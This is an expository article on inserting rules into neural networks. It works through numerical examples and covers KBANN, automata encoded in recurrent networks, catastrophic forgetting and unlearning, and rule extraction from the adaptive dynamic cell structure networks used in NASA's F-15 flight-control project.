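# Rule insertion into neural networks: confining an adaptive network to a region of its inputs and making it forget data

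## What it means to write a rule into a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers using adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on examples, comparing its outputs with known correct answers, and changing each weight slightly to reduce the error. Rule insertion means making the network also follow an if-then statement that a person wrote and that the examples may not contain. Engineers use it to give a network expert knowledge before training, to correct something the network has learned wrong, and to keep its outputs within limits.

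In *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1994) reviewed early work by several groups that had turned logical rules, fuzzy rules (rules with graded terms such as "large"), grammars and mathematical equations into networks. Most of the difficulties arise in keeping a network inside a permitted region of its inputs while it continues to learn, and in making a network forget something on purpose.

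### What a network stores

Consider a very small network with two inputs, an aircraft's speed *s* as a fraction of the speed of sound and its altitude *a* in kilometres. The single output is the size of a correction to the controls:

output = *w* × max(0, *s* − 0.5) + 0.1 × max(0, *a* − 3)

The expression max(0, …) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks built from this operation, called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), are very common. Training has set the weight *w* to 10, so at speed 0.75 and altitude 6 the output is 2.8.

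Suppose an engineer decides that the output at speed 0.75 should be below 2 instead of 2.8. The engineer can only change weights, because the network contains no line reading "at speed 0.75, apply 2.8" to edit. Lowering *w* to 6 reduces the output at speed 0.75 to 1.8. But *w* affects the output at every speed above 0.5, so the change also reduces the output at speed 0.9 from 4.3 to 2.7, where no change was needed.

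In the 1990s, Kasabov contrasted rule-based systems with neural networks in *Investigating the Adaptation and Forgetting in Fuzzy Neural Networks*. Every rule in a rule-based system is a separate module, and a programmer can add or delete one without rebuilding the rest. But a neural network's knowledge is distributed over its connections, so adding or deleting a piece of it "is not directly possible".

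Later studies of trained networks support this. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) describes language models in which a single fact is spread across many neurons (the network's individual computing units) and a single neuron helps represent many facts, partly because there are more facts than neurons. A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this usually works because any one input involves few of the features, so most of the possible interference between them never occurs.

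The overlap makes it hard to remove one feature without affecting others. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that a weight change aimed at one person or thing also shifts the model's representation of others that share its directions. Removing neurons is no more precise. In the experiments of *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), performance fell quickly under simple pruning, because ordinary training doesn't concentrate a skill in a few neurons. But *The Knowledge Microscope* reports that editing feature directions erased private facts from language models more often than editing neurons did.

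In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) trained a network to classify breast tumours, translated it into a list of 14 rules and built a second network that computes exactly those rules. They could then delete individual rules. The full set classified 89% of test cases correctly. Deleting Rule 3 reduced accuracy to 36%, while deleting three other rules together raised it to 92%. Even in a list, deleting one rule can have large effects, but the person deleting it knows which rule is gone and can measure the effect.

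### Rules, regions and the insert-train-extract cycle

The engineer's wish can be written as a rule with an if-part and a then-part: *if the speed is between 0.7 and 0.8 and the altitude is between 5 and 7, the output is at most 2*. The rule's region is the set of inputs that satisfy the if-part. Here each input has a lower and an upper limit, so the region is a box, which looks like a rectangle on a chart of speed against altitude.

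*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement φ(*x*) ⇒ ψ(*N*(*x*)), where φ is a condition on the input *x* alone and ψ is a condition on the network's output *N*(*x*). The rule applies to the network if it is true for every possible *x*. The correction to *w* = 6 fixed the one point the engineer was looking at, but the rule still does not apply, because the output is 2.2 at the top corner of the box (speed 0.8, altitude 7). The rule holds only when *w* is at most 5.33. With *w* = 5, the largest output in the box is 1.9.

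The check was easy because this output rises with both inputs, which makes the top corner the worst case. Large networks generally have no such shortcut. Wurm proves that deciding whether a rule of this kind holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be confirmed quickly, but there is no known method that can quickly establish, for every network, that no counterexample exists. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network whose output reaches 1 somewhere in a given box exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always quickly check the rule "inside the box, the output is below 1" could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks may be much easier to check.

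Rule extraction translates what a trained network does into rules that a person can read. Methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs are fast and suit almost any network, but Elsarrar (2019), in *Rule Extraction and Insertion*, notes that they are less likely to recover all the rules than methods that examine the weights. Neither kind guarantees a faithful copy. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, warn that extracted rules can leave out things the network does and include things it does not do, usually because many connections too weak to appear in a rule together affect the output.

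Rule insertion goes the other way, from a rule to a network that follows it. The engineer can write the rule into the starting weights, the network's structure, the training procedure, or a network that has already finished training. Towell and Shavlik combined insertion with extraction by inserting rules into a network, training it on examples, and then extracting the revised rules. Kasabov describes making this a cycle by inserting the extracted rules back into the network and training it again.

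In the example, the engineer would start the network at *w* = 5 and train it on recorded flights. If those flights called for somewhat larger corrections, extraction might return the same box with a limit of 2.3. Towell and Shavlik would count that as a success, because the knowledge they insert "need be neither complete nor correct" and training is meant to improve it. But if the limit of 2 protects the airframe, the change is a failure, because the insert-train-extract cycle has revised a rule that should have stayed fixed.

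### Confining a network to a region

Confining a network to a region can mean any of three things, and each can hold without the other two.

*The network learns only from inputs in the region.* A filter passes only flights inside the box to the training procedure. If the correct answer at speed 0.75 and altitude 6 is 2.8, training will still arrive at *w* = 10, and the output will break the limit of 2. The network will also still produce an output at speed 0.9, where it has had no training examples.

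*The network produces an output only for inputs in the region.* A gate blocks the output whenever the speed or altitude is outside the box. The network may have been trained on flights at any speed, and its output inside the box may still be 2.8.

*The outputs stay within a limit for every input in the region.* With *w* = 5, the output never exceeds 2 inside the box. The network can still produce an output at speed 0.9, and it can still learn there.

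A gate on a network's inputs cannot replace a limit on its outputs, as a medical case shows. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) studied networks that predict blood glucose for people who take insulin. They describe a network's "domain of validity" as, roughly, the region of inputs for which its outputs are valid, and a gate would naturally go there. They also require that, all else being equal, more insulin must lower the predicted glucose. A network that broke this rule could lead an automatic pump to give more insulin to someone whose glucose was already low, with a risk of coma or death. The input in such a case might look ordinary, and a gate would then let it through.

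The insulin rule compares two inputs, so it does not directly fit the if-then form above. Wurm shows how to make it fit by running two copies of the network side by side, one with the lower dose and one with the higher, and treating the pair as a single larger network. The comparison then becomes an ordinary condition on the larger network's inputs and outputs.

### Forgetting by accident and on purpose

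Catastrophic forgetting is the unwanted loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data. Kasabov measured it by training an ordinary network on one stretch of a series of unemployment figures until its error there was 0.013. After he trained the network further on the next stretch alone, its error on the first stretch rose to 0.055. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) traces losses of this kind to superposition, in which features compete for limited room in the network.

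Whether such a loss is harmful depends on the task. In Kasabov's examples, a network that predicts share prices should forget two-year-old prices and keep only the general patterns, while a speech recogniser that adapts to a new speaker should keep what it learned from earlier ones.

An engineer may want a network to forget a rule or a set of data. If the airframe has been strengthened and the limit of 2 is no longer needed, the engineer wants the limit gone throughout the box, including at speeds and altitudes that appear in no recorded flight. If instead a faulty sensor corrupted ten of the hundred training flights, the engineer wants to remove whatever those ten contributed. The outputs may hardly change if the other ninety support the same answers.

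*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the two aims separate names. It uses "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour that the chosen examples illustrate, and "untraining" for removing only the influence of those examples. After untraining, a network may still predict the examples correctly. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", sets the strictest standard for the second aim. Under this standard, called exact unlearning, the result must match what training without the chosen data would have produced. Changing the network's output is not enough to meet it. An engineer could make the small network output zero at every point the faulty sensor recorded, but the ten flights would still have shaped *w*.

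### Soft and hard rules

A soft rule is one the network is encouraged to follow but may break. Shavlik describes a simple way to make one. Many training procedures let weights decay towards zero, but in a network with inserted rules they can decay towards their inserted values instead. This favours the original knowledge but still lets training change it.

The small network shows what this achieves. Let the inserted value be *w* = 5, let the flight data favour *w* = 10, and let both pulls grow with the square of the distance. Training then minimises

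(*w* − 10)² + λ(*w* − 5)²

where λ is the rule strength. The minimum lies at *w* = (10 + 5λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the weight settles at 7.5, well above the 5.33 that the rule allows. Only from λ = 14 does the rule hold. That value is safe only for this data: if later flights favour *w* = 20, the same λ gives *w* = 6, and the top corner of the box is back at 2.2. Raising λ further helps until the next change in the data, and all the while it makes the network worse at learning whatever the flights have to teach.

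A hard rule is one the network cannot break on any input in the region. The engineer could add a last step that caps the output at 2 whenever the input is inside the box. The rule then holds whatever the value of *w*. However, with *w* = 10 and altitude 6, the output jumps from 2 to about 3.3 as the speed passes 0.8, and a flight controller may need smooth transitions between neighbouring regions.

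A hard rule can also be wrong. Alsowail and colleagues built 14 rules into the computation of a second network and claim that a prediction outside the rules is mathematically impossible. But they obtained the rules from a decision tree that only approximates the original network, which had classified 94% of the cases correctly. The guarantee covers whether the second network follows the rules, but not whether the rules match the original network or are medically sound.

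### Networks that learn after deployment

If a network's weights stay fixed after training, an engineer can check a rule once and rely on the result. An adaptive network keeps changing its weights or structure while in use, so a rule that holds when it is installed can fail an hour later. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes one such network, a controller that NASA allowed to learn in flight on a modified F-15 in 2006.

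Suppose the small network starts at *w* = 5, where the safety limit holds over the whole box. The aircraft then spends an hour at speed 0.9, where the right correction is 4.3, and training raises *w* towards 10. Once *w* passes 5.33, the limit fails at the top corner of the box, even though none of the new data came from inside the box. This unintended loss of an earlier rule during later training is called catastrophic forgetting.

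Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, observe that traditional software assurance methods do not account for systems that change after deployment. They suggest extracting rules repeatedly as the network adapts, but each set of rules describes the network only at the time of extraction, and the network may break a limit between extractions. Training can also change what a network's units represent. Towell and Shavlik assume that a unit built to represent one condition continues to represent it. They found this usually true in the networks they examined, but cite earlier work suggesting that it may not hold in general.

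Four questions therefore apply to every method of inserting a rule.

- **Where is the rule written?** It may sit in the starting weights, in the structure, in the training procedure or in a step after the output, and further training can overwrite some of these and not others.
- **Does it hold over its whole region?** Correct outputs at tested points are weaker evidence than a proof for every input in the box, as the failure at *w* = 6 showed.
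- **Does it survive further learning?** A starting value of *w* = 5 does not. A cap that returns *w* to 5.33 whenever training pushes it higher does, and so does the step that cuts off the output.
- **What does it remove?** The cap lowers the output at speed 0.9 and altitude 6 from 4.3 to about 2.4, although the rule does not cover that speed. The cut-off leaves that output alone, but it only hides the larger values inside the box. The weight that produces them is still there, and they return if anyone takes the cut-off away.

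## Logical rules and automata set as starting weights

The most direct place to write a rule is in a network's starting weights. *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier, 1990) introduced KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), a system that does this with logical rules. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) later described it in full. KBANN builds a network that gives the same answers as a list of rules an expert believes to be roughly right. It then trains the network on examples with backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to an error.

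### From a list of rules to a network

Every unit in a KBANN network multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the products and subtracts a threshold. It passes the result *z* through the logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which is close to 1 when *z* is large and positive, close to 0 when *z* is large and negative, and 0.5 when *z* is zero. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false".

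The known facts become input units, the final conclusions become output units, and the intermediate conclusions become hidden units in between. One number *w* then fixes all the weights that come from the rules:

- For an AND rule, each condition that must be true gets a link of weight *w*, and each condition that must be false gets a link of weight −*w*. The threshold is (*P* − ½)*w*, where *P* is the number of conditions that must be true.
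- For an OR, each alternative gets a link of weight *w*, and the threshold is *w*/2.

*P* excludes negated conditions because a satisfied negated condition adds nothing to the sum. The rule "A if B and C and D and not E" therefore has a threshold of 2.5*w*, the same as "A if B and C and D".

Towell and Shavlik usually set *w* to 4, which worked well in their tests. The threshold for the three-condition rule is then 10. If B, C and D are all true, the sum is 12, the net input is +2 and the output is about 0.88. If one of them is false, the sum is 8, the net input is −2 and the output is about 0.12. If all three are true but the forbidden condition E is also true, E's link subtracts 4 from the sum and the output is again about 0.12.

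Before KBANN can set these weights, it has to rewrite some of the rules. Suppose Y follows either from conditions 1, 2 and 3 or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven fed directly into the unit for Y, the unit would have to switch on whenever three conditions were true. Conditions 1, 3, 4 and 7 would then switch it on too, although they satisfy neither rule. KBANN avoids this by giving each rule its own hidden unit and combining the outputs of the two units with an OR.

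The remaining steps prepare the network for training. KBANN adds input units for facts that the expert thinks relevant but the rules don't mention, and extra hidden units if the user asks for them. It connects each layer fully to the next with links of weight zero, then adds a tiny random number to every weight and threshold. These additions have almost no effect at first, but training can strengthen any of them.

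Towell and Shavlik justify the translation by assuming that true conditions are close to 1 and false ones close to 0. With *w* = 4 this holds only roughly, and the error grows when rules feed into other rules. If the conditions of a three-condition rule are themselves the conclusions of three-condition rules, its inputs are 0.88 instead of 1, so its output is only 0.64. A third layer of the same kind outputs 0.09, which means "false", although every fact at the bottom is true. Errors also add up across alternatives. If five alternatives feed an OR unit and each has one false condition, their outputs of 0.12 together raise the OR unit to 0.60. A larger *w* reduces both problems. With *w* = 8 the third layer still outputs 0.97.

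Numerical inputs also make it harder to confine a rule to an exact region. KBANN can represent a quantity such as speed by dividing it into ranges and giving each range an input unit, but its formula spreads activation over all the ranges, so no unit is fully on or fully off at any speed. A rule for speeds between 0.7 and 0.8 would therefore take effect gradually around those limits instead of applying exactly between them. Towell and Shavlik implemented these inputs but tested mainly inputs with named or true-or-false values.

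### The promoter experiment

In the best-known test of KBANN, the network classifies sequences of 57 nucleotides (the DNA letters A, G, C and T) by whether they contain a promoter, a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, to which the protein RNA polymerase binds. Each position in the sequence has four input units, one per letter.

Noordewier drew up 14 rules from the biological literature. Under these rules, a sequence is a promoter if it has the right "contact" and the right "conformation". Contact requires a matching pattern at each of two places, about 10 and about 35 positions before the start of the gene, with four alternative patterns for each place. The examples were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. Applied directly, the rules classified all 106 as non-promoters.

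Towell and Shavlik trained on 105 of the sequences, tested on the one left out, and repeated this until each sequence had been the test case once. They ran this procedure for each combination of eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of small random starting weights, training 11,660 networks in total. They classified each sequence by the average output of the ten networks, and counted it as an error if the classification was wrong in most of the eleven orderings.

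KBANN made fewer errors than two techniques proposed by biologists and six methods that learn only from examples: ordinary backpropagation, the decision-tree method ID3, nearest neighbour, the similarity-based method PEBLS, the single-layer perceptron, and the clustering method Cobweb. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1990), the public page for the dataset, lists 4 errors in 106 for KBANN and 8 for ordinary backpropagation.

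The difference is four sequences from a small dataset, so the exact ratio means little. The developers of PEBLS had also reported four errors on the same data, but Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce that result with their own version of the method.

The advantage is clearer when examples are scarce. In a separate test with 26 sequences held back, KBANN needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with all 80. Ordinary backpropagation needed more than 50 to approach its final level. KBANN's error rate was about 20 points lower than backpropagation's with very few examples, and still about four points lower with the full training set. KBANN also did better than other systems that start from rules. With 80 training examples, its error rate was 7.5%, against 14.2% for FOCL, a program that revises logical rules directly. FOCL could use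 the promoter rules only after a slight modification.

Towell and Shavlik ran two further tests to find the source of KBANN's advantage. In one, they kept KBANN's structure but replaced the weights from the rules with small random ones. These networks did worse than KBANN and no better than ordinary networks. In the other, they took ordinary networks and at first connected the hidden units only to the DNA positions that the rules mention, then added the missing links step by step. This helped, but the best of these networks still did significantly worse than KBANN. Apparently both the structure and the weights are needed, because only the combination gives the network ready-made intermediate conclusions such as "contact".

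A second DNA task shows a drawback of inserting rules. The task is to recognize splice junctions, the points at which a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of the genetic message. KBANN started from 23 rules that classified 61% of the examples correctly. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)* lists its error rates with about 1,000 examples as 7.6% on one kind of junction, 8.5% on the other and 4.6% on sequences with no junction. Ordinary backpropagation had 5.7%, 10.8% and 5.3%. Weighted by how common the classes are, the overall error rates are nearly equal, at about 6.3% for KBANN and 6.8% for backpropagation. When Towell and Shavlik used the largest training set available, ordinary backpropagation came out two points ahead. One explanation they consider is that the inserted rules keep the network from finding a solution very different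 from the one the rules propose, even when there is enough data to do better without them.

### What training does to wrong and missing rules

To find out how good the rules need to be, Towell and Shavlik damaged the promoter rules and trained networks from the damaged versions. The results depended heavily on the kind of damage.

Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm. KBANN still beat an ordinary network when one was added for every two original conditions. Adding random rules made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence that training can correct them. A random rule with four conditions matches only about one DNA sequence in 256, so most of the added rules probably never applied to any example. Deleting rules did more harm, and KBANN kept its advantage only when no more than about 10% of them were deleted. Reversing conditions, so that a rule required the opposite of what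 it should, did the most harm. Once about 30% of the conditions were reversed, the networks did worse than ordinary networks that had started without rules.

Towell and Shavlik conclude that it is better to say too much in the inserted rules than too little, but better to say nothing than something "absolutely false". They measured the error rate of the whole network, which doesn't show whether training corrected a particular false rule or just compensated for it elsewhere.

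A false rule with large weights is hard to correct by training. With the usual squared error, backpropagation corrects the output unit in proportion to (*a* − *d*) × *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the unit's output and *d* the desired one. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is close to zero whenever the output is near 0 or 1, whether or not it is right. Suppose a three-condition rule applies where the right answer is 0. With *w* = 4, the output is 0.88 and the product is 0.09. With *w* = 12, the output is slightly more wrong, at 0.998, but the product is only 0.0025.

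Towell and Shavlik replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, which removes this factor at the output. The corrections become proportional to 0.88 and 0.998, so a confident mistake now produces a large change. But the factor remains in the hidden units, where most of the inserted rules are. An error signal sent back to a hidden rule is multiplied by the weight of the link it travels along and by that rule's own *a*(1 − *a*). The product is about 0.42 with *w* = 4 and about 0.03 with *w* = 12, so the stronger rule receives a signal 14 times weaker. Its net input also has to fall further to get below zero, from +6 instead of +2.

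A missing rule causes a different problem, because training can strengthen the zero-weight links but cannot add units. Unless the user has provided spare hidden units, the network can make up for a missing rule only by changing an existing rule to cover both. Towell and Shavlik list this as a limitation of KBANN, because it can force correct rules to change and leaves the network very hard to interpret. They point to later work by Opitz and Shavlik that adds units during training.

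KBANN also does not let users mark one rule as more certain than another, because it applies the same *w* to all of them. The exception is a rule the user marks as "definitional". KBANN connects the rule's conclusion only to its stated conditions, and training cannot change those weights. Towell and Shavlik froze some of the units in the splice-junction network this way.

Freezing a rule does not by itself protect the behaviour that depends on it. If a rule that concludes "overheating" is frozen but the rule "shut down if overheating" is not, the overheating unit will go on recognising the same conditions, but training can weaken its link to the shutdown unit until overheating no longer causes a shutdown. To secure the behaviour, an engineer has to freeze every rule between the inputs and the output. That part of the network then learns nothing, which may be appropriate for a safety rule.

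### Reading the revised rules out

After training, the rules no longer exist as a list. Towell and Shavlik's 1993 paper on extraction, *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, recovers them in the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". The method is called M-of-N after this form, and it goes through the network one unit at a time:

1. It groups the incoming links that have similar weights and gives every link in a group the average weight.
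2. It removes groups that never make the difference between the unit being on and off.
3. It retrains the thresholds, with the weights held fixed, to make up for the averaging.
4. It writes each unit as a rule about how many conditions from each group must be true, and simplifies the result.

For example, the rule "A if B and C and D" might be inserted with weights of 4 and a threshold of 10. Training might then leave those weights at 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0, raise the weight of a fourth condition, E, from zero to 3.6, and give a fifth condition, F, a weight of 0.2. The first four links form a group with an average weight of 3.9. At that average, three links add up to 11.7, which is above the threshold, and two add up to 7.8, which is below it. F never changes the outcome, so it is left out, and the extracted rule is "A if at least three of B, C, D and E".

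Training barely changed the weights from the original rule, which required B, but the network now accepts C, D and E without B. Checking only whether training had preserved the inserted weights would miss this change. Extracting a rule from the trained network reveals it, though the extracted rule is only an approximation.

KBANN accepts M-of-N rules as input, with a threshold of (*M* − ½)*w*, so an expert can correct the extracted rule, reinsert it and train the network again. If the expert restores the requirement for B, for example, the next round of training can remove it again unless the rule is frozen.

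### Automata as weights in a recurrent network

KBANN does not allow cyclic rules, so a conclusion cannot depend on its own earlier value. Many tasks need that dependence. For example, a program that checks whether a message follows a protocol has to remember what it has already read. Towell and Shavlik mention an extension of KBANN to cyclic rules, and Giles and Omlin (1993) studied such rules in recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs at the next step. Elsarrar illustrates Giles and Omlin's process next to Towell and Shavlik's as a model for inserting rules.

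The rules in this case describe a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. For each state and symbol, a transition rule specifies the next state. The machine accepts the string if it finishes in one of the states chosen as accepting. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can accept strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged.

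The network has one unit for each state and one input for each symbol. Its weights apply to pairs, so a weight *W*(*i*, *j*, *k*) counts only when state *j* is active and the symbol *k* arrives, and it then pushes towards state *i*. With *S*(*j*) for the activity of state *j*, and *I*(*k*) equal to 1 for the current symbol and 0 for the others, the next activity of state *i* is

σ( Σ *W*(*i*, *j*, *k*) × *S*(*j*) × *I*(*k*) − *H*/2 )

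Here Σ means the sum over all pairs of state and symbol, and *H* is the rule strength. To insert a transition from state *j* to state *i*, the engineer sets the matching weight to +*H*. If the transition leaves state *j*, a weight of −*H* switches *j* off.

| Transition rule | Weight +*H* | Weight −*H* |
|---|---|---|
| In "even", on 0, stay in "even" | "even" to "even" on 0 | none |
| In "even", on 1, go to "odd" | "even" to "odd" on 1 | "even" to "even" on 1 |
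| In "odd", on 0, stay in "odd" | "odd" to "odd" on 0 | none |
| In "odd", on 1, go to "even" | "odd" to "even" on 1 | "odd" to "odd" on 1 |

An engineer who knows only some of an automaton's transitions can insert those, start the other weights at small random values, and train the network to learn the rest.

### How strong the transitions have to be

In KBANN, a signal weakens as it passes through layers of rules. A recurrent network sends the signal through the same units again with every symbol, so processing a long string is like sending the signal through very many layers.

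The effect is easy to calculate for a string of 0s, which should not change the state. If the activity of the current state is *x*, its next value is σ(*H*(*x* − ½)). With *H* = 4, a state that starts at 1 falls to 0.88, then 0.82, then 0.78, and continues towards 0.5. The inactive state rises towards 0.5, and the network eventually loses the information about whether the number of 1s was even or odd. This happens for every *H* up to 4. Above 4, the activity can settle at a value higher than 0.5. With *H* = 8, it stays at about 0.98 however many 0s follow, and for this two-state automaton *H* = 8 is enough for any string.

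Larger automata need a larger *H*, because the activity of inactive states never falls to exactly zero. Suppose that on the symbol *a* twenty states all lead to the same state *q*, one of them being *q* itself, while another state *p* leads back to itself. The network starts in *p* and reads a string of *a*s, so *q* should stay off. With *H* = 8, each inactive state has an activity of about 0.02 after the first symbol. Together the twenty states raise the activity of *q* to 0.25 at the second symbol and to 0.58 at the third, so the network is then in two states at once. With *H* = 12, the activity of *q* stays below 0.01.

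Omlin and Giles later proved that, for an automaton of any size, a network built in this way classifies strings of any length correctly if *H* is large enough, and they worked out how large *H* must be for a given number of states. This completely answers the second of the four questions, because the inserted rules hold for every possible input string, not just those someone has tested. The proof covers any amount of use, but only with the weights the engineer set, so it no longer applies once further training changes them.

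### A strong rule that turns out to be wrong

Giles and Omlin treated *H* as a measure of how much to trust a rule. They expected a strong correct rule to shorten training, because the network starts closer to the answer, and a strong wrong rule to be hard to correct. In experiments with a randomly generated automaton, they found that training kept correct transitions and could repair wrong ones.

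When a network with *H* = 8 holds a state at 0.98, a small disturbance to that state shrinks to about 17% of its size with each symbol, which keeps the state stable. Backpropagation sends its error signal back through the same steps, so the signal shrinks by the same factor. If a wrong transition occurred ten symbols before the end of the string, less than a ten-millionth of the signal reaches it. With *H* = 5, which is just enough to hold a state through a run of 0s, nearly 1% would reach it. But *H* = 5 is too weak for strings that alternate between 0 and 1, where the state fades again.

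The same property therefore makes an inserted automaton reliable over long strings but hard to correct by training on them. Training on short strings first can reduce the problem, because the training signal passes through fewer steps. This helps only if the short strings expose the mistake, and they may not expose a wrong transition between two rarely visited states.

A strong rule is hard to correct, but this does not protect it permanently. It resists change most when its units are far from the middle of their range. Once enough examples have pushed a unit closer to 0.5, the factor *a*(1 − *a*) grows and later corrections go faster, so a rule that seems stable through a long period of training can still change quickly afterwards. A large *H* slows both the correction of a mistake and the erosion of a correct limit, so it does not indicate whether the rule should have survived.

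### Refinement and erasure

Training that refines a rule can also erase it, as the promoter experiment shows. The networks made only four errors on 106 examples, so they must have recognised at least 49 of the 53 promoters, and the inserted rules reject every one of those. The networks succeeded because training had overruled the rules on almost every promoter in the dataset.

Towell and Shavlik would not see this as an objection, since they insert rules for training to improve. The promoter rules were useless as a classifier, so nobody wanted to preserve them as written. They were valuable because they specified which positions matter and how to combine them, and the comparison with randomly started networks shows that this information survived in some form. If a biologist's rule requires six exact letters but real promoters often have only five of them, a network that relaxes the requirement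 has learned something about real promoters.

The reply is convincing for knowledge of this kind, and the experiments support it. It doesn't apply to the limit that protects the airframe, because recorded flights include no broken airframes. Backpropagation uses only weights and errors, so it relaxes such a limit in the same way it relaxes an over-strict description of a promoter.

Towell and Shavlik had two tools that could separate the cases, freezing weights and penalizing weights for moving away from their inserted values. The penalty belongs with the methods that keep acting during training. They tried it, but did not use it in any of the experiments in their paper. They also trained each network only once, on a fixed set of examples, and did not test what happens to inserted rules in an adaptive network.

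Deliberate forgetting doesn't work well either. Setting an inserted rule's weights back to zero would also remove any other function its units had acquired in training, and would leave in place any changes the rule had caused in the rest of the network.

### Later use

The translation has remained in use beyond the DNA tasks. Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2023), in *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Knowledge*, adapted KBANN to assess learners' computational thinking. Their data came from an educational game in which players build small programs out of icons to steer a mouse through a maze. They followed the original steps closely, from rewriting the rules to adding the small random numbers, and then extracted rules from the trained network. They report that it generalised better than networks trained on data alone, including two trained on data enlarged with artificial examples.

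A made-up example used to explain the method shows that inserted rules can easily be too strict. Under its rules, a learner counts as motivated only if they both spend time watching learning materials and use the forum, and only motivated learners can perform well. None of the ten learners in the accompanying table does both, so the rules, applied literally, would classify none of them as good performers, just as the promoter rules recognised no promoters. Training would have to loosen the rules before they were useful.

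Hooshyar and colleagues also have a conflicting aim. They want the inserted knowledge to give control over the network's behaviour and to stop it from learning misleading correlations in the data. Their algorithm gives the links from the rules high weights, then trains the network on the examples with backpropagation. High weights make the rules slower to change, which may be enough for one round of training on a modest dataset. They give control only if the designer also fixes the connections, which the paper mentions as an option.

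## Rules as cells in a flight-control network

Training can spread a KBANN rule over many weights, including links that started at zero. A dynamic cell structure (DCS) is a network that stores what it learns more locally, in cells that each have a position among the possible inputs. The cell nearest to an input determines the output, so the natural place for a rule about a box of inputs is a cell in the middle of the box. NASA used a DCS that learned in flight, and the engineers who had to verify it worked out how to turn its cells into rules. In 2019 Elsarrar published a way to do the reverse.

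### The F-15 project

Darrah and colleagues worked on the Intelligent Flight Control project, run jointly by NASA's Dryden and Ames research centres, Boeing Phantom Works, the Institute for Scientific Research and West Virginia University. The project aimed to build a control system that could adapt when part of an aircraft failed. Its test aircraft was a modified F-15 with extra control surfaces near the nose, engine nozzles that could redirect the thrust, and digital controls that could simulate the failure of an actuator (a device that moves a control surface). The first version of the system had completed its flight tests by 2004, two years before the F-15 flights mentioned earlier.

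That version contained two kinds of neural network. One finished training before the flight and supplied baseline estimates of the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly the forces and turning moments on the aircraft change when, for example, the nose rises or a control surface moves. The other, the DCS, kept learning during the flight to account for changes such as those after an actuator failure. There were five DCS networks, each for a different force or moment. The one for pitching (the nose moving up or down) took Mach number, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip angle as inputs.

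NASA was already looking for ways to verify such networks. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) had written about the problem for Dryden and Ames in *Verification and Validation of Neural Networks for Aerospace Applications*. Darrah and colleagues consider the DCS a particular concern because it can add and rearrange cells in flight, and so develop into many configurations, some of which may be wrong.

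### How the cells learn

Each cell has a centre *w*, a list with one value for each input variable. When an input *v* arrives, the network finds the nearest centre. The inputs nearer to one centre than to any other make up that cell's region, known as a Voronoi region. If two cells have centres at speeds 0.70 and 0.80, the border between their regions is at 0.75.

Each new input then changes the network in three ways:

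1. The nearest centre moves part of the way towards the input. Its new position is *w* + *e*(*v* − *w*), where *e* is a fraction chosen by the designer. With *e* = 0.1, an input at speed 0.79 moves a centre from 0.75 to 0.754.
2. The cells connected to the nearest cell also move towards the input, by a fraction that the designer sets separately.
3. The connection between the nearest and second-nearest cells goes to full strength, 1. The network multiplies every other connection by a "forgetting constant" α and deletes any that falls below a threshold.

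With α = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, a connection disappears after 22 inputs that do not renew it. This kind of forgetting affects only the record of which cells are neighbours. If the aircraft spends a long time at one speed, the connections between cells for other speeds fade, but the cells themselves remain in position for when the aircraft returns to those speeds.

An input moves only the nearest cell and the cells connected to it, so the DCS has some protection against catastrophic forgetting, which the small network with a single weight *w* lacked. An hour of inputs at speed 0.9 would not move a cell at 0.75 unless the change spread to it through a chain of neighbours. The inputs could still move the border of that cell's region, because a border depends on the centres on both sides.

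The designer also has to choose the units, because they affect which centre is nearest. In raw numbers, a difference of 500 feet in altitude would outweigh any possible difference in Mach number. Elsarrar converted all the variables to a scale of roughly 0 to 100 to deal with this problem in data on American counties, which mixed percentages, dollars and rates per thousand people.

### Reading a box from each cell

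To extract rules from a DCS, Darrah and colleagues record which cell is nearest to each input in the data. For each cell, they take the smallest and largest value of every variable among the inputs matched to it. These values are the limits of a box, which becomes the if-part of a rule. The then-part is a category if the network classifies inputs, or a range of outputs if it computes numbers.

They applied this method to networks trained on data from an F-15 flight simulator. One of the resulting rules covers Mach numbers from 0.73926 to 0.7738, altitudes from about 20,271 to 21,234, angles of attack from 2.15 to 2.46 and sideslip angles close to zero. For inputs in these ranges, the rule gives a change in pitching moment with angle of attack of between 0.346 and 0.409.

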